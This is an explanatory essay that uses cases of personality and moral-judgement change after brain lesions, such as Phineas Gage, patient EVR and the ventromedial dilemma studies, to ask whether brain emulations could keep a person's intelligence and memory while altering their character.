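# Personality change after small brain injuries as evidence on the fidelity of brain emulation

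## What is a brain emulation, and what could it get wrong about a person?

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces the internal workings of a particular brain closely enough to think and act as the brain's owner would. Popular writing often calls the idea "uploading". Nobody has emulated a human brain, or even a mouse's, but neurologists have long documented patients whose brains changed slightly. After a small stroke, an injury behind the forehead or the first years of a dementia, some patients reason and remember about as well as before but become reckless, cold or indifferent. An emulation with small mistakes would also be a slightly altered version of someone's brain. How much these patients can teach us about emulation depends partly on how builders would make an emulation and what they would accept as success.

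The term "emulation" comes from computer science. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) distinguish it from simulation in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. A simulation matches a system's outward behavior, while an emulation also matches the internal causes of that behavior. In their formal version, a brain has a state x, which changes under inputs I by some rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and it produces outputs O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own rule F, simulates the brain if it starts in nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and produces the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the brain if F is also the same rule as f once the two systems' states are matched up.

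Sandberg and Bostrom themselves point out that the definition is too demanding if taken strictly. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny initial difference between two copies grows until they behave differently. They suggest a softer standard that requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the noise already in a brain, so that whatever the model does is something the original might have done. That seems the right standard for character too. Nobody is equally patient every day, so an emulation fails if its conduct drifts outside the original person's range, not if it snaps at a friend one afternoon.

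### From tissue to running model

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap divides brain emulation into scanning, interpretation and simulation. Scanning starts with a chemically preserved brain, which technicians slice and image. Neurons, the brain's signalling cells, send signals along thin fibres called axons and pass them to other neurons at junctions called synapses. The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres across, so the experts at the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap wanted an imaging resolution of about 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres.

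Interpretation turns the images into a model. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice and people correct its mistakes. This produces a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which and through how many synapses. Modellers also have to estimate how strong each connection is and whether it excites or inhibits the receiving neuron. In the last stage, a computer runs the network forward moment by moment, with a simulated body attached so that movement changes what the senses receive. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) also lists recording activity in living brains as a necessary capability, because it gives modellers data to fit and check the model against.

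The simplest form of the last stage shows most clearly how much guesswork it involves. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) explains this form using a fruit fly model that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024. Each neuron adds up its inputs, slowly leaks charge, and fires when it crosses a threshold. All neurons have the same threshold and time constants. The strength of a connection is its number of synapses, with a plus or minus sign, times a single constant for the whole brain that the modellers found by trial and error. This crude model predicted which neurons drive feeding and grooming, and experiments confirmed most of the predictions.

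According to *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2026), a connectome leaves out the actual strength of synapses, the electrical properties of each cell and the state of the neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin that adjust how large populations of neurons respond. A static image cannot show what the neuromodulators were doing at a given moment. Fitting the missing values to recorded activity does not guarantee the right ones, because many different combinations produce the same activity. A model can therefore match all the available data and still have the wrong values.

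### The field in late 2026

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. They call something an emulation only if it covers nearly all of a brain's neurons, follows an accurate map of the synapses, distinguishes types of cell and runs at the speed at which neurons fire. They do not require it to include neuromodulators or learning.

The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons. Researchers have mapped its wiring about ten times, but they have recorded only around half of its neurons at once. The best-known recent worm model, BAAIWorm, joins detailed neurons to a simulated body. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) classes it as a model of one kind of behaviour, not a digital twin of the whole nervous system. Davy Deng, an MIT doctoral student who works on the worm, concludes in the McGovern Institute's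 *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that a wiring diagram alone does not contain enough information to simulate a brain. Recordings of larval zebrafish, which have about 100,000 neurons, cover roughly 80% of the brain. The Allen Institute reported in May 2026 that scientists expect full emulations of the zebrafish larva and the fruit fly in three to eight years.

Most progress since then has been in flies. In September 2026, an international group published the complete wiring of a male fly's brain and nerve cord. The map covers 166,700 neurons and took 44 years of human labour, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). Males and females largely share their sensory and motor neurons. Just under 5% of the male's brain neurons are found only in males or differ in form between the sexes,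 and these cluster in regions that handle decisions, where they help to produce different responses to the same stimulus. This suggests that a modest difference in wiring, in the right regions, can change how an animal responds to what it senses while leaving its senses and movements much the same. The comparison with brain damage is loose, though, because 5% of a fly's brain is thousands of cells and the difference evolved.

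The closest thing to a working emulation of a whole nervous system is also of a fly. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) took the wiring of one female, 172,433 neurons by their count, kept the parameters of Shiu's model without tuning them, and connected the network to a simulated body. The simulated fly walked around obstacles and reached 95% of 32 odour sources. When they shuffled each neuron's partners but kept its number of connections, the figure fell to 18%, so the fly's success depended on which neurons were connected to which.

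The same network is wrong in many places. The team tested 15 pathways whose roles in living flies were already known from experiments, and only seven fully met the criteria it had set beforehand. An odour activated 68% of the cells central to odour learning, compared with 5 to 10% in a real fly, until the team scaled down one class of synapse. A neuron called APL inhibits those cells in the fly but excites them in the model, because the method that predicts a neuron's transmitter from images misidentified APL's transmitter. The simulated fly still found its odours despite this error. The example does not involve personality, but it shows that a model can contain an error that its headline score does not reflect.

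In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) deliberately built a more extreme case by connecting a worm's neural wiring to a fly's body and training an artificial network to translate between the two. The combination has no biological meaning, yet it produced highly realistic fly walking. Lifelike behaviour in a trained model therefore shows little about whether its internal workings are right. This objection applies less to Minnick's untrained network, because there was no training to hide a mismatch.

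Emulating a mammal's brain is much further off. The largest dense map of mouse brain covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and the McGovern Institute puts a complete mouse map 10 to 15 years away. The largest such map of human brain also covers about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain. Supercomputers can already run networks the size of a human brain. *CerebroSim* (2026) is one example, but its wiring derives from diffusion imaging, a type of brain scan that shows large fibre bundles but not synapses, and its connections do not change with experience. A network like that does not reproduce any particular person's wiring. According to the Allen Institute's article, emulating a human brain is a few decades away.

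### What the builders would count as success

Jeffrey Brown, another MIT doctoral student in the McGovern Institute's article, says that scientists have not agreed on what "good enough" means. The fullest attempt to define it is still the set of ordered levels of success in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap.

| Level | Name | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of the brain's components at one size scale, with their properties and interactions |
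| 1b | Complete scan | A high-resolution three-dimensional scan of the whole brain |
| 2 | Brain database | Scan and parts list together, with a one-to-one match between scanned and modelled objects |
| 3 | Functional brain emulation | Activity of the general kind that brains have, such as deep sleep or wakefulness |
| 4 | Species generic brain emulation | The full range of human behaviour and capacity to learn |
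| 5 | Individual brain emulation | Activity characteristic of one particular brain, correct responses, and most of that brain's memories and skills |
| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | The ability to fill a social role, such as a job; at the limit, people who know the original cannot tell the two apart |
| 6b | Mind emulation | Conscious experience of the kind the original brain would have had |
| 6c | Personal identity emulation | A continuation of the original person |

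At level 5, the emulation becomes a particular person. The description of this level covers responses, memories and skills, but doesn't list character separately. "Correct responses" could reasonably include character, since how a person reacts to an insult or an unlocked cash box is a response. But the description doesn't specify which responses to check, and it is easier to check whether an emulation remembers its wedding than whether it would keep a promise that had become inconvenient.

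The other part of the level 5 criterion, that the emulation must resemble the original brain more than any other brain does, is weaker than it looks. A man with a small frontal injury almost certainly meets it when compared with his former self. His brain is still far more like the one he had last year than like anyone else's, and he has kept most of his memories and skills. Yet his wife may say he is not the man she married. If he could satisfy most of level 5, so could an emulation with a comparable fault.

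Level 6a comes closer to testing for character because people who knew the original judge the emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom consider all the sixth-level criteria poorly understood and hard to apply, and they concentrate on levels 1 to 5. *ApproxBrain* (2026), which concerns simplified wiring-based models, makes a more workable distinction between adequacy, which is whether the model still performs its task, and fidelity, which is a graded measure of how closely its behaviour matches the original's. One reduced circuit reportedly kept its rhythm but no longer adjusted the rhythm's frequency to the stimulus, so it would count as adequate but score poorly on fidelity. For a whole person, fidelity means closeness to the original in brain activity, abilities, memories and character, and a high score on three of these does not guarantee a high score on the fourth.

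It is also unclear how much detail an emulation needs to reproduce an individual. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that below some scale a summary can replace the fine detail, and they accept that emulation is infeasible if no such scale exists. Most participants in their workshop put the cut-off somewhere between networks of firing neurons and the chemistry inside cells. Some thought that capturing an individual's properties would require at least the electrical detail of each cell, including its state of neuromodulation, which current maps lack.

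### The parts of a person and the parts of a brain

Character, in the sense that matters for emulations, means a person's lasting dispositions in motivation, self-control, feeling for others and moral conduct. Intelligence is the ability to reason and solve unfamiliar problems. Memory covers events, facts and practised skills. Personality traits are lasting tendencies such as being outgoing, anxious or conscientious. They partly overlap with character, but someone who grows quieter at parties has changed in personality and hardly in character. Impulse control is the ability to resist momentary temptations. Moral values are what a person believes to be right, and people may not act on the values they state.

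Suppose that after a small stroke, a bookkeeper still balances the accounts, knows every client by name, and says when asked that stealing is wrong, but has begun to steal from the petty cash. Her intelligence, memory and stated values are intact. Her impulse control or her concern for others has changed, and an hour of tests in a clinic might not show it.

An injury can change one of these faculties and spare another because they depend on different tissue, although none of them is confined to a single place. Most neuron cell bodies lie in the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, or in clusters deep inside. White matter, the bundles of long axons, connects the regions. In the frontal lobes, behind the forehead, the upper outer parts contribute heavily to deliberate reasoning. The lower middle part, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, is involved in valuing options and in social emotion;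 it overlaps the orbitofrontal cortex above the eyes. The temporal lobes, at the sides of the head, contain the hippocampus, which people need to form new memories of events, and the amygdala, which responds to threats and other things of emotional importance. Reports on patients whose conduct has changed also often mention two other areas of cortex: the insula, hidden in the fold between the frontal and temporal lobes, and the anterior cingulate, on the inner face of each hemisphere.

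Below the cortex, the basal ganglia help to select and start actions, and the thalamus passes signals to and from nearly all of the cortex. This makes the thalamus a hub, a region that links many others. A tiny lesion, an area of damaged or destroyed tissue, can therefore disturb distant regions. Because small groups of cells supply dopamine and serotonin to much of the brain, a chemical change can also alter behavior without destroying any tissue.

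### The inference

The argument from patients to emulations runs as follows.

1. Small damage to a brain can change a person's character while leaving intelligence and memory much as they were.
2. Emulations will contain small errors.
3. Some of those errors would affect the emulated brain in the way that damage affects a living one.
4. So an emulation might be able and articulate, and remember the original's life, and yet differ from the original in character.

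The first step is a medical claim that evidence from patients can settle. The second is hard to doubt after the fly models, at least for early emulations. The third is the most doubtful of the four, and people who make the argument informally tend to skip it. A stroke destroys tissue in one place, but modelling errors may be spread across many parts of the brain. If they are random, they vary independently from part to part and largely cancel. If they are systematic, they push many parts the same way and accumulate. The reversed sign of the fly's APL neuron is a fault in one identifiable place, somewhat like a lesion, whereas a wrong serotonin setting throughout a brain would be more like the effect of a drug. Some people also expect an emulation either to work or to fail outright, in which case the patients would be a poor guide. The conclusion is only that the outcome might happen, which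 a few good cases could establish, but estimating how likely it is would take much more evidence.

Some writers on AI safety have proposed emulating trustworthy people as a safer route to advanced AI, arguing that such a system would start out with human motives. That proposal depends on the emulation keeping the person's character as well as their abilities. If small errors can remove someone's restraint or concern for others and leave the rest intact, the emulation would still sound like that person but would no longer be trustworthy.

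## Can frontal damage change character and spare intelligence?

Phineas Gage, a railway foreman in Vermont, is the best-known person whose character changed after a brain injury. On 13 September 1848, when he was 25, an accidental explosion drove a tamping iron up through his left cheek and out of the top of his head. The tapered iron was over a metre long and weighed about six kilograms. Gage spoke within minutes and climbed a flight of stairs about an hour later.

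John Harlow, Gage's doctor, gave the fullest description of what followed in *Recovery from the Passage of an Iron Bar through the Head*, which he read to a medical society in 1868. By his account, Gage's employers had considered him their most capable foreman but refused to take him back in April 1849 because his mind had changed so much. His friends said he was "no longer Gage". Harlow described him as fitful, profane and impatient of advice, and said he made plans that he soon dropped for others.

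Harlow judged Gage's intellectual faculties "decidedly impaired, but not totally lost" and called him "a child in his intellectual capacity". Yet people usually cite Gage as a man who lost his character and kept his intelligence. *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, for instance, says he had no impairment of memory or intelligence. Nobody gave Gage anything like a modern test, and the anecdotes conflict. Two months after the accident, Gage paid for goods at a store with his usual accuracy. But according to Harlow's first report, quoted in *Case studies of focal prefrontal lesions in Man* (Loring and Meador, 2006), Gage would not take a thousand dollars for a few pebbles.

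Later writers also made the change in his character worse than the record supports. Macmillan (2008), in *Phineas Gage*, points out that Harlow summarised the change in fewer than 200 words. From this, textbooks and popular accounts created a violent, drunken drifter with sexual problems, hardly recognisable from the original sources. The psychologist Richard Griggs checked 23 recent textbooks and found that most still distorted the story, according to the British Psychological Society's *What the textbooks don't tell you about Phineas Gage*. Before 1868, accounts had instead understated the change. A Harvard surgeon, Henry Bigelow, had declared Gage "quite recovered in faculties of body and mind", and most American medical journals that mentioned the case followed him.

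Gage probably recovered in part. He worked at a livery stable for about a year and a half and then drove stagecoaches in Chile for about seven years. The run from Valparaiso to Santiago started at four in the morning and took 13 hours. Macmillan argues that a permanently disinhibited man could not have managed the horses, the fares and the passengers in a country whose language he had to learn. The University of Akron's *Psychosocial Adaptation*, where Macmillan makes this case, cites a doctor who knew Gage in Chile and saw "no impairment whatever of his mental faculties". This is a single remark recorded by another doctor, but the years of steady work are hard to explain if Gage never recovered. Macmillan suspects that the job's fixed routine helped him relearn self-control. A woman with severe damage to both orbitofrontal regions made a similar recovery after a housemate gave her a written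 daily schedule.

Damage like Gage's does not always change a person. *E.L., a modern-day Phineas Gage* describes a patient with a very similar injury who showed no change in social behaviour, self-control or work over eight years of testing. Signs that his brain was compensating appeared only in more demanding tests, in which he did several things at once.

### Patient EVR

In 1985, Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a much better documented case, a patient they called EVR. He was an accountant and comptroller with a long marriage and a record of prudent behaviour. When he was 35, after his personality had begun to change, doctors found a large meningioma, a tumour of the brain's covering, pressing on both frontal lobes from below. Surgeons removed it, but the operation left him with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex and the lower inner surface of both frontal lobes. Scans showed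 no damage elsewhere.

EVR went back to work after three months. He then resigned to start a building business with a former colleague the firm had dismissed, and lost all his savings. Several later employers fired him for lateness and disorganisation. His wife left him, he moved in with his parents, and a second marriage also ended in divorce. He later planned a luxury travel business, driving wealthy people around the country in a motor home. According to Loring and Meador, he could spend a whole day shaving and washing his hair. He compared brands and prices at length before buying a small item, and he would not throw away dead houseplants, old phone books or five broken television sets.

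Two years after surgery, EVR had a verbal IQ of 120, a performance IQ of 108 and a memory quotient of 140, on scales where 100 is average. He also did well on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, finding all six categories in only 70 sorts. In this test, a person must discover a sorting rule that changes without warning, and people with frontal damage often score poorly. His results on a standard personality questionnaire were normal. One evaluator concluded that his problems were emotional, not neurological, and required psychotherapy. Some people thought he was malingering.

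He could also say what a sensible person ought to do. When examiners described a psychiatrist who refused to treat a patient because the patient had once eaten human flesh to survive, EVR answered that the psychiatrist's duty was to treat people, not to judge them. He still knew social rules but did not apply them in his own life. The usual tests missed this problem, which raises questions about the tests as well as about EVR.

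EVR's case shows that superior intelligence and memory can coexist with a ruinous change in conduct, which in him remained stable for at least eight years. He became unreliable and lost his sense of priorities and his ability to carry out a plan, but his manners and temper stayed appropriate, and accounts of his case mention no theft or violence. His case therefore shows a change in motivation and self-control, which are part of character, but is much weaker evidence about honesty or kindness. An emulated accountant with EVR's fault would be intelligent and courteous but unable to get the accounts done.

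### Feelings as a guide to choice

Damasio's explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis. Good and bad outcomes produce bodily reactions, such as sweating or a faster heartbeat, which people experience as feelings. According to the hypothesis, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex learns which situations go with which reactions. When a similar choice comes up again, this region reactivates the old reaction, or a representation of it elsewhere in the brain, and the feeling steers the person towards or away from an option before they have reasoned it through. If damage destroys this link, the person can still list the consequences of each option, but none feels worse than the others. That would explain how EVR could agonise over a small purchase and then put his savings into a bad partnership.

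Antoine Bechara, Damasio and their colleagues tested the idea with the Iowa Gambling Task. Players draw cards from four decks, two that make money in the long run and two that lose it. Healthy players gradually move to the good decks. They also start to sweat slightly before drawing from a bad deck, which skin electrodes can detect. Patients with ventromedial damage kept choosing the bad decks and did not sweat beforehand, as Schneider and Koenigs (2017) recount in *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex*.

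The main objection is that players may not need hidden bodily signals to do well at the game. Its designers thought players could not consciously keep track of four decks. In 2004 Tiago Maia and James McClelland questioned players more carefully and found that those who chose well could usually say which decks were better, so the sweating might be a consequence of that knowledge. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah explained the patients' failure differently. The bad decks open with a run of wins, so players first learn to like them and then have to change their minds. When Fellows and Farah reordered the cards so that the losses came early, patients with ventromedial damage played normally.

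Damage to the upper outer frontal lobes can also lower scores on the task, though Schneider and Koenigs cite a study of 344 patients in which poor performance was most strongly associated with ventromedial damage. This dispute is only about the mechanism, since EVR's working life fell apart whether he lacked bodily signals or had trouble revising his preferences.

A patient known as MJ makes the mechanism look more complicated still. *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making* (Manohar, Lockwood and colleagues, 2021) describes him at 59, 29 years after an assault damaged his ventromedial prefrontal cortex on both sides. He had returned to a demanding job, but he hugged strangers, flew into rages that could last an hour and sometimes needed more than half an hour to choose from a menu. He seemed to have little empathy. His reasoning scores ran from average to high average, although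 he was poor at recalling stories and lists of words. He performed normally on the Iowa Gambling Task.

Manohar and colleagues gave MJ a different game. On each of 160 turns, he chose one of two colours and then bet between £1 and £20 that it would win. Each colour won either 30% or 70% of the time, and the odds changed every dozen turns or so. Both colours could be bad at once, so a good player had to know when to bet low. MJ won £114, more than any of the 33 healthy controls, who averaged about £14. His advantage came from betting high when he was likely to win, as he was not significantly better at picking winning colours.

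The controls let their previous bet influence the next one. They also bet less when the colour they had rejected looked good, though this had no bearing on the odds of the colour they had chosen. Both biases were weaker in 16 patients with medial frontal damage on one side, and the first was also weaker in MJ. The 16 also bet more overall and averaged only about £8.

MJ is only one man, his head injury may have caused microscopic damage that a scan cannot show, and he had 29 years to adapt. The group's average winnings are hard to interpret because nine of its 16 members did not finish every turn. But MJ does show that someone can be more rational than healthy people by one reasonable measure and still be difficult to live with. If an emulation did better than its original on a test of decision-making, that would not show that the copying had gone well, and the improvement might even result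 from a fault.

### What relatives report

Doctors publish cases like EVR and MJ because they are striking, so the cases cannot show how often damage to this region changes people. *Acquired Personality Disturbances Associated With Bilateral Damage to the Ventromedial Prefrontal Region* (Barrash, Tranel and Anderson, 2000) compared seven patients who had ventromedial damage on both sides with 14 who had other prefrontal damage and 36 who had damage outside the prefrontal cortex. People who knew the patients well rated them on 30 characteristics, using a questionnaire now called the Iowa Scales of Personality Change.

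The relative rates each characteristic twice, as it was before the damage and as it is now. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* describes a version with seven-point scales on which three is the level of a typical adult. Statements beside the points help the relative choose a rating. Relatives are supposed to rate only the behaviour, whatever they believe caused it. Twenty-six of the scales cover characteristics known to change after ventromedial damage. The other four, which include vanity and frugality, check for relatives who simply rate everything as worse.

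The patients with ventromedial damage on both sides had higher rates of acquired disturbance on 13 characteristics than those with damage outside the prefrontal cortex. These included blunted emotion, irritability, poor judgement, social inappropriateness, lack of persistence and lack of insight. Comparing them with other neurological patients was a good choice, because any serious illness can leave a person irritable or low. But seven patients is a very small group, and relatives may remember too kindly what the patients were like before the damage. Schneider and Koenigs report that later work by the same laboratory found a similar pattern in a larger group.

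Frontal damage can change personality in several ways. In *"Frontal lobe syndrome"?*, Barrash and Stuss separated patients with focal damage into four types. The first had disturbances of nearly every kind, the second had poorly controlled emotions and behaviour, the third had little emotion or energy, and the fourth was mainly anxious and distressed. A relative might describe a patient of any type as "not himself", so we learn little from that phrase alone about what has gone wrong.

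*Forensic psychiatric analysis of organic personality disorders after craniocerebral injury* gives rougher estimates of frequency from a larger sample, 1,027 people in Shanghai whose head injuries had led to a forensic assessment. Assessors diagnosed a personality disorder in 52.7% of those with frontal or temporal damage and in 11.0% of those without it. People in legal cases are not typical of everyone with a head injury, and the first figure combines frontal and temporal damage. But selection alone is unlikely to explain a fivefold difference. Nearly half of the people with frontal or temporal damage received no such diagnosis.

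Frontal damage often lowers intelligence too. In *Cognitive reserve and cognitive performance of patients with focal frontal lesions*, frontal patients as a group scored below healthy controls at solving unfamiliar problems. The comparison probably understates the difference, because it excluded dozens of patients who could not cope with the tests, most of whom had very large lesions. Frontal damage can therefore produce EVR's combination of high scores and a ruined life, especially when the damage is low and near the midline, but it usually does not.

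### When the damage can be undone

Surgeons can remove a tumour and see whether the old character comes back, but they cannot reverse a stroke. In 2003 Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow described a 40-year-old schoolteacher with no known history of sexual interest in children who began to collect child pornography and made advances to his young stepdaughter. He knew that this was wrong and tried to conceal it. A court offered him a treatment programme instead of prison, but the programme expelled him because he kept propositioning people there.

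The night before his sentencing he went to hospital with a headache, and a scan revealed a large tumour displacing his right orbitofrontal cortex. The behaviour stopped after surgeons removed the tumour, and about seven months later he was able to return home. Within a few months the headaches were back and he was secretly collecting pornography again. The tumour had regrown, and a second operation stopped the behaviour again.

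His conduct changed with the tumour through two removals and a regrowth, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Fear of prison does not easily explain the timing either, since it had failed to restrain him before the first operation. The case is a weaker example of spared abilities, because he also had trouble writing and copying drawings. He had also been interested in pornography since his youth, so the tumour may have weakened his restraint without creating a new desire.

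K.M., whose case Loring and Meador retell, recovered his character after an operation that removed far more tissue than the tumour operations did. He had fractured his skull at 16 and developed severe epilepsy. He also became violent and stubborn, and seemed to enjoy frightening the neighbours. When he was 27, the surgeon Wilder Penfield removed about a third of his frontal lobes by mass, taking tissue from both sides. K.M.'s measured IQ rose from 83 to 94, though a different version of the test may explain part of the gain. His relatives later described him as his "old self", and he served in the army until a seizure ended his service.

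Donald Hebb, the psychologist who studied K.M. with Penfield, concluded that abnormal tissue can do more harm than missing tissue. The scarred region had been disturbing healthy parts of the brain, and removing it let them work properly. A badly modelled region in an emulation would usually send wrong signals to the rest of the model rather than no signals, which is closer to K.M.'s condition before his operation than after it.

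K.M.'s surgery restored a character that an earlier injury had spoiled, but some patients seem to end up with a better character than they ever had. In 2018, Marcie King and colleagues used the Iowa scales to study 97 people after a stroke, the removal of a tumour or a similar event. Friends or relatives of 22 of them reported an improvement in at least one area of personality or behaviour. These patients tended to have damage at the front tips of the frontal lobes or in the upper outer part of the right frontal lobe.

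They had also had more disturbed personalities beforehand. King and colleagues suggest that the damage had toned down extreme traits. But some of the 22 may have improved because people with extreme ratings tend to score closer to average the next time, whatever happens to them, and because an irritable man has more room to improve than a placid one. The link to particular regions is some evidence that chance doesn't explain all of the improvement. In an emulation, an improvement of this kind would still be an error. Even if the family welcomed a copy that was gentler than the original, it would have lower fidelity than one that kept the original's bad temper.

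### Damage in childhood

EVR had about 35 years to learn how to behave before his tumour, and he could still recite what he had learned. Children with similar damage may never learn it. In *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage*, Anderson, Bechara and colleagues studied two adults with prefrontal damage from infancy. One, a woman, was run over by a vehicle at 15 months old. She seemed to recover within days, but at three she did not respond normally to punishment, and as a teenager she stole from her family and shops and attacked people. When she had a baby, she was insensitive to its needs. The other patient had a tumour removed from his right frontal lobe at three months old. He grew up to lie often and without evident motive, to steal, and occasionally to assault people.

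Both behaved more antisocially than adults with comparable lesions and, unlike adults such as EVR, could not give sensible answers to social questions.

An injury later in childhood seems to fall in between. Bahia, Takada and colleagues (2013), in *Prefrontal damage in childhood and changes in the development of personality*, describe a man who was struck on the head by an iron bar at age nine. He had been a well-mannered boy and an excellent student, but after the injury he became quarrelsome and disobedient. As an adult he attacked friends over trifles and once punched his son for little reason. His IQ was 109, he could recite long passages of the Bible, and he remembered stories better than most people. Unlike the patients with damage from infancy, he felt guilty about what he did and partly understood his problem. Bahia and colleagues suggest that a nine-year-old has already learned most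 social rules, but they note that the injury spared much of his left frontal lobe, which might explain the difference just as well.

Any plausible first emulation would copy an adult, whose moral education would already be in the scanned brain. EVR is therefore a closer comparison than the childhood cases. An emulation with damage like his would know the rules and explain them well. The childhood cases would matter more if someone emulated a young child, or if an emulation had to relearn its social behaviour after it started to run.

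### How large the lesions are

Most of these injuries are small only compared with the whole brain. The 16 patients with one-sided damage in Manohar and colleagues' study had lesions averaging 17.5 cubic centimetres (standard deviation 11.5). That volume is slightly more than a tablespoon, or a little over 1% of the brain, and would normally contain hundreds of millions of neurons. Within this group, patients with larger lesions did not reliably bet or win more or less than the others.

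The famous cases involve at least as much damage. Harlow removed an ounce or more of brain protruding from Gage's skull, and the iron and the later infection destroyed more. EVR's tumour was large enough to compress both frontal lobes. Schneider and Koenigs note that ventromedial lesions typically affect both the underside and the inner surface of the frontal lobe and span several anatomical areas. The equivalent in an emulation would be a fault that disabled or distorted most of a region, such as one wrong setting for a cell type common there.

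## Does brain damage change moral judgement itself?

EVR's case showed that someone can know a moral rule without acting on it. Judgement and feeling can also vary separately from knowledge and conduct. Suppose someone short of money finds a wallet containing several hundred pounds and the address of its wealthy owner. She knows the rule if she can say that people should return lost property. She judges the case when she decides whether the rule holds here, where the owner would hardly miss the cash. She feels the rule's force if the thought of keeping the money makes her uncomfortable. Her conduct is what she then does with the wallet.

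A person whose brain damage affects only their conduct may have lost self-control but kept their values. If the damage also changes their judgements or feelings, they may have come to care about different things. In an emulation, a change in values would be harder to correct than weak self-control, because the emulation might not think anything was wrong.

### Sacrificing one to save several

Before 2007, researchers had studied the moral reasoning and conduct of patients with frontal damage, but rarely their judgements of particular cases. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (2007), Koenigs, Young and colleagues tested six patients who had acquired ventromedial damage on both sides in adulthood. The damage came from a burst artery in four patients and from surgery for a meningioma in two. Their IQs ranged from 84 to 143. A neuropsychologist rated their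 social emotions from interviews and relatives' reports, and found severely reduced empathy, embarrassment and guilt in five patients and milder losses in the sixth. The researchers compared them with 12 patients with damage elsewhere in the brain and 12 healthy people.

Everyone answered yes or no to 50 imaginary scenarios. Eighteen had no moral content. Eleven were moral but "impersonal", such as keeping the cash from a lost wallet, or diverting a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one. The other 21 were "personal" and much more upsetting, such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar. In eight of the personal scenarios, almost everyone in the comparison groups gave the same answer. In the other 13, which Koenigs and colleagues called high-conflict, people disagreed and took longer to answer.

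One of the high-conflict scenarios takes place on a submarine under an iceberg. An explosion has destroyed most of the oxygen and injured a crewman, who will die whatever anyone does. The rest of the crew will suffocate before they reach the surface unless the captain shoots the dying man. Participants say whether they would kill him to save the others.

To answer, a reader has to follow the story, see that one death prevents several, and remember that killing is wrong. The patients seemed able to do all of this. In one low-conflict scenario, a driver finds a bleeding hiker who may lose his leg without prompt treatment, but whose blood would ruin the car's leather seats. The patients all refused to leave him there, as they refused every other act in the low-conflict set. A person who knows the rule about helping the injured can get this case right without feeling anything. On the submarine,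 the rule against killing conflicts with the aim of saving as many people as possible. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that most people's horror at shooting a crewmate weighs against doing it, and that the patients felt too little of that horror for it to affect their answers.

On the high-conflict scenarios, the patients' odds of saying yes were 4.7 times those of the healthy group and 5.4 times those of the other brain-damaged patients. They said yes more often than either group in all 13 of these scenarios. Their answers to the impersonal and non-moral scenarios did not differ detectably from those of either group. However, six patients is a very small sample, and the comparison with the healthy group only just reached statistical significance.

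Ciaramelli, Muccioli and colleagues (2007), in *Selective deficit in personal moral judgment following damage to ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, compared seven patients with 12 healthy people in Italy and found the same pattern. The patients also answered the personal dilemmas faster than the healthy group. Moretto, Làdavas and colleagues (2010), in *A psychophysiological investigation of moral judgment*, repeated the result while measuring how much people sweated. Healthy people sweated slightly before they agreed to a personal harm, and those who sweated more agreed less often. The patients did not sweat beforehand, which supports the idea that they lacked a feeling that restrains healthy people.

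*Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* (2014), a paper on people who have trouble identifying their own emotions, lists ten studies that found more utilitarian answers after ventromedial damage, frontal head injury or frontotemporal dementia. The result therefore does not depend on one sample. But two research groups, in Iowa and Bologna, did much of the work on focal ventromedial damage, and patients with this damage are rare enough that some may have taken part in more than one study.

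The age at which the damage occurs also matters. The University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical for moral competency* describes a later study in which people with damage from childhood also accepted harmful acts that served only their own interests. Patients with adult damage still rejected those acts, which fits the earlier evidence that adults keep the rules they have learned.

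### The opposite shift

Cornelia McCormick and colleagues gave the same 50 scenarios to five men whose hippocampi had shrunk after an immune disease, and to 11 healthy men. Their paper, *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, reports that the patients judged more by duties and prohibitions, and less by consequences, than the healthy men did. The patients agreed to the harmful act in 33.8% of the high-conflict scenarios, compared with 65.0% for the healthy men. The two groups answered the other scenarios similarly. The patients remembered events poorly but reasoned normally and had no trouble following the stories.

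Afterwards, the healthy men said they had felt horror at the idea of killing someone but had then vividly pictured the scene and thought about the lives they would save. Many had settled on a rule, such as accepting the sacrifice if the victim was already dying. The patients mostly went by a gut feeling that harming anyone was wrong, and few pictured the scene in any detail. McCormick and colleagues think the patients could not imagine the rescue clearly enough for it to outweigh the horror. The patients sweated more than the healthy men on every kind of scenario, including one about harvesting turnips, so some of the extra sweating may have been general nervousness.

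The patients' hippocampi were smaller than the healthy men's, by about 17% on the left and about 12% on the right. The total difference is less than one cubic centimetre of tissue, far less than most of the frontal lesions described so far, although the remaining tissue may not have worked normally. The patients' memory was also impaired, so they are not examples of a moral change with other abilities intact.

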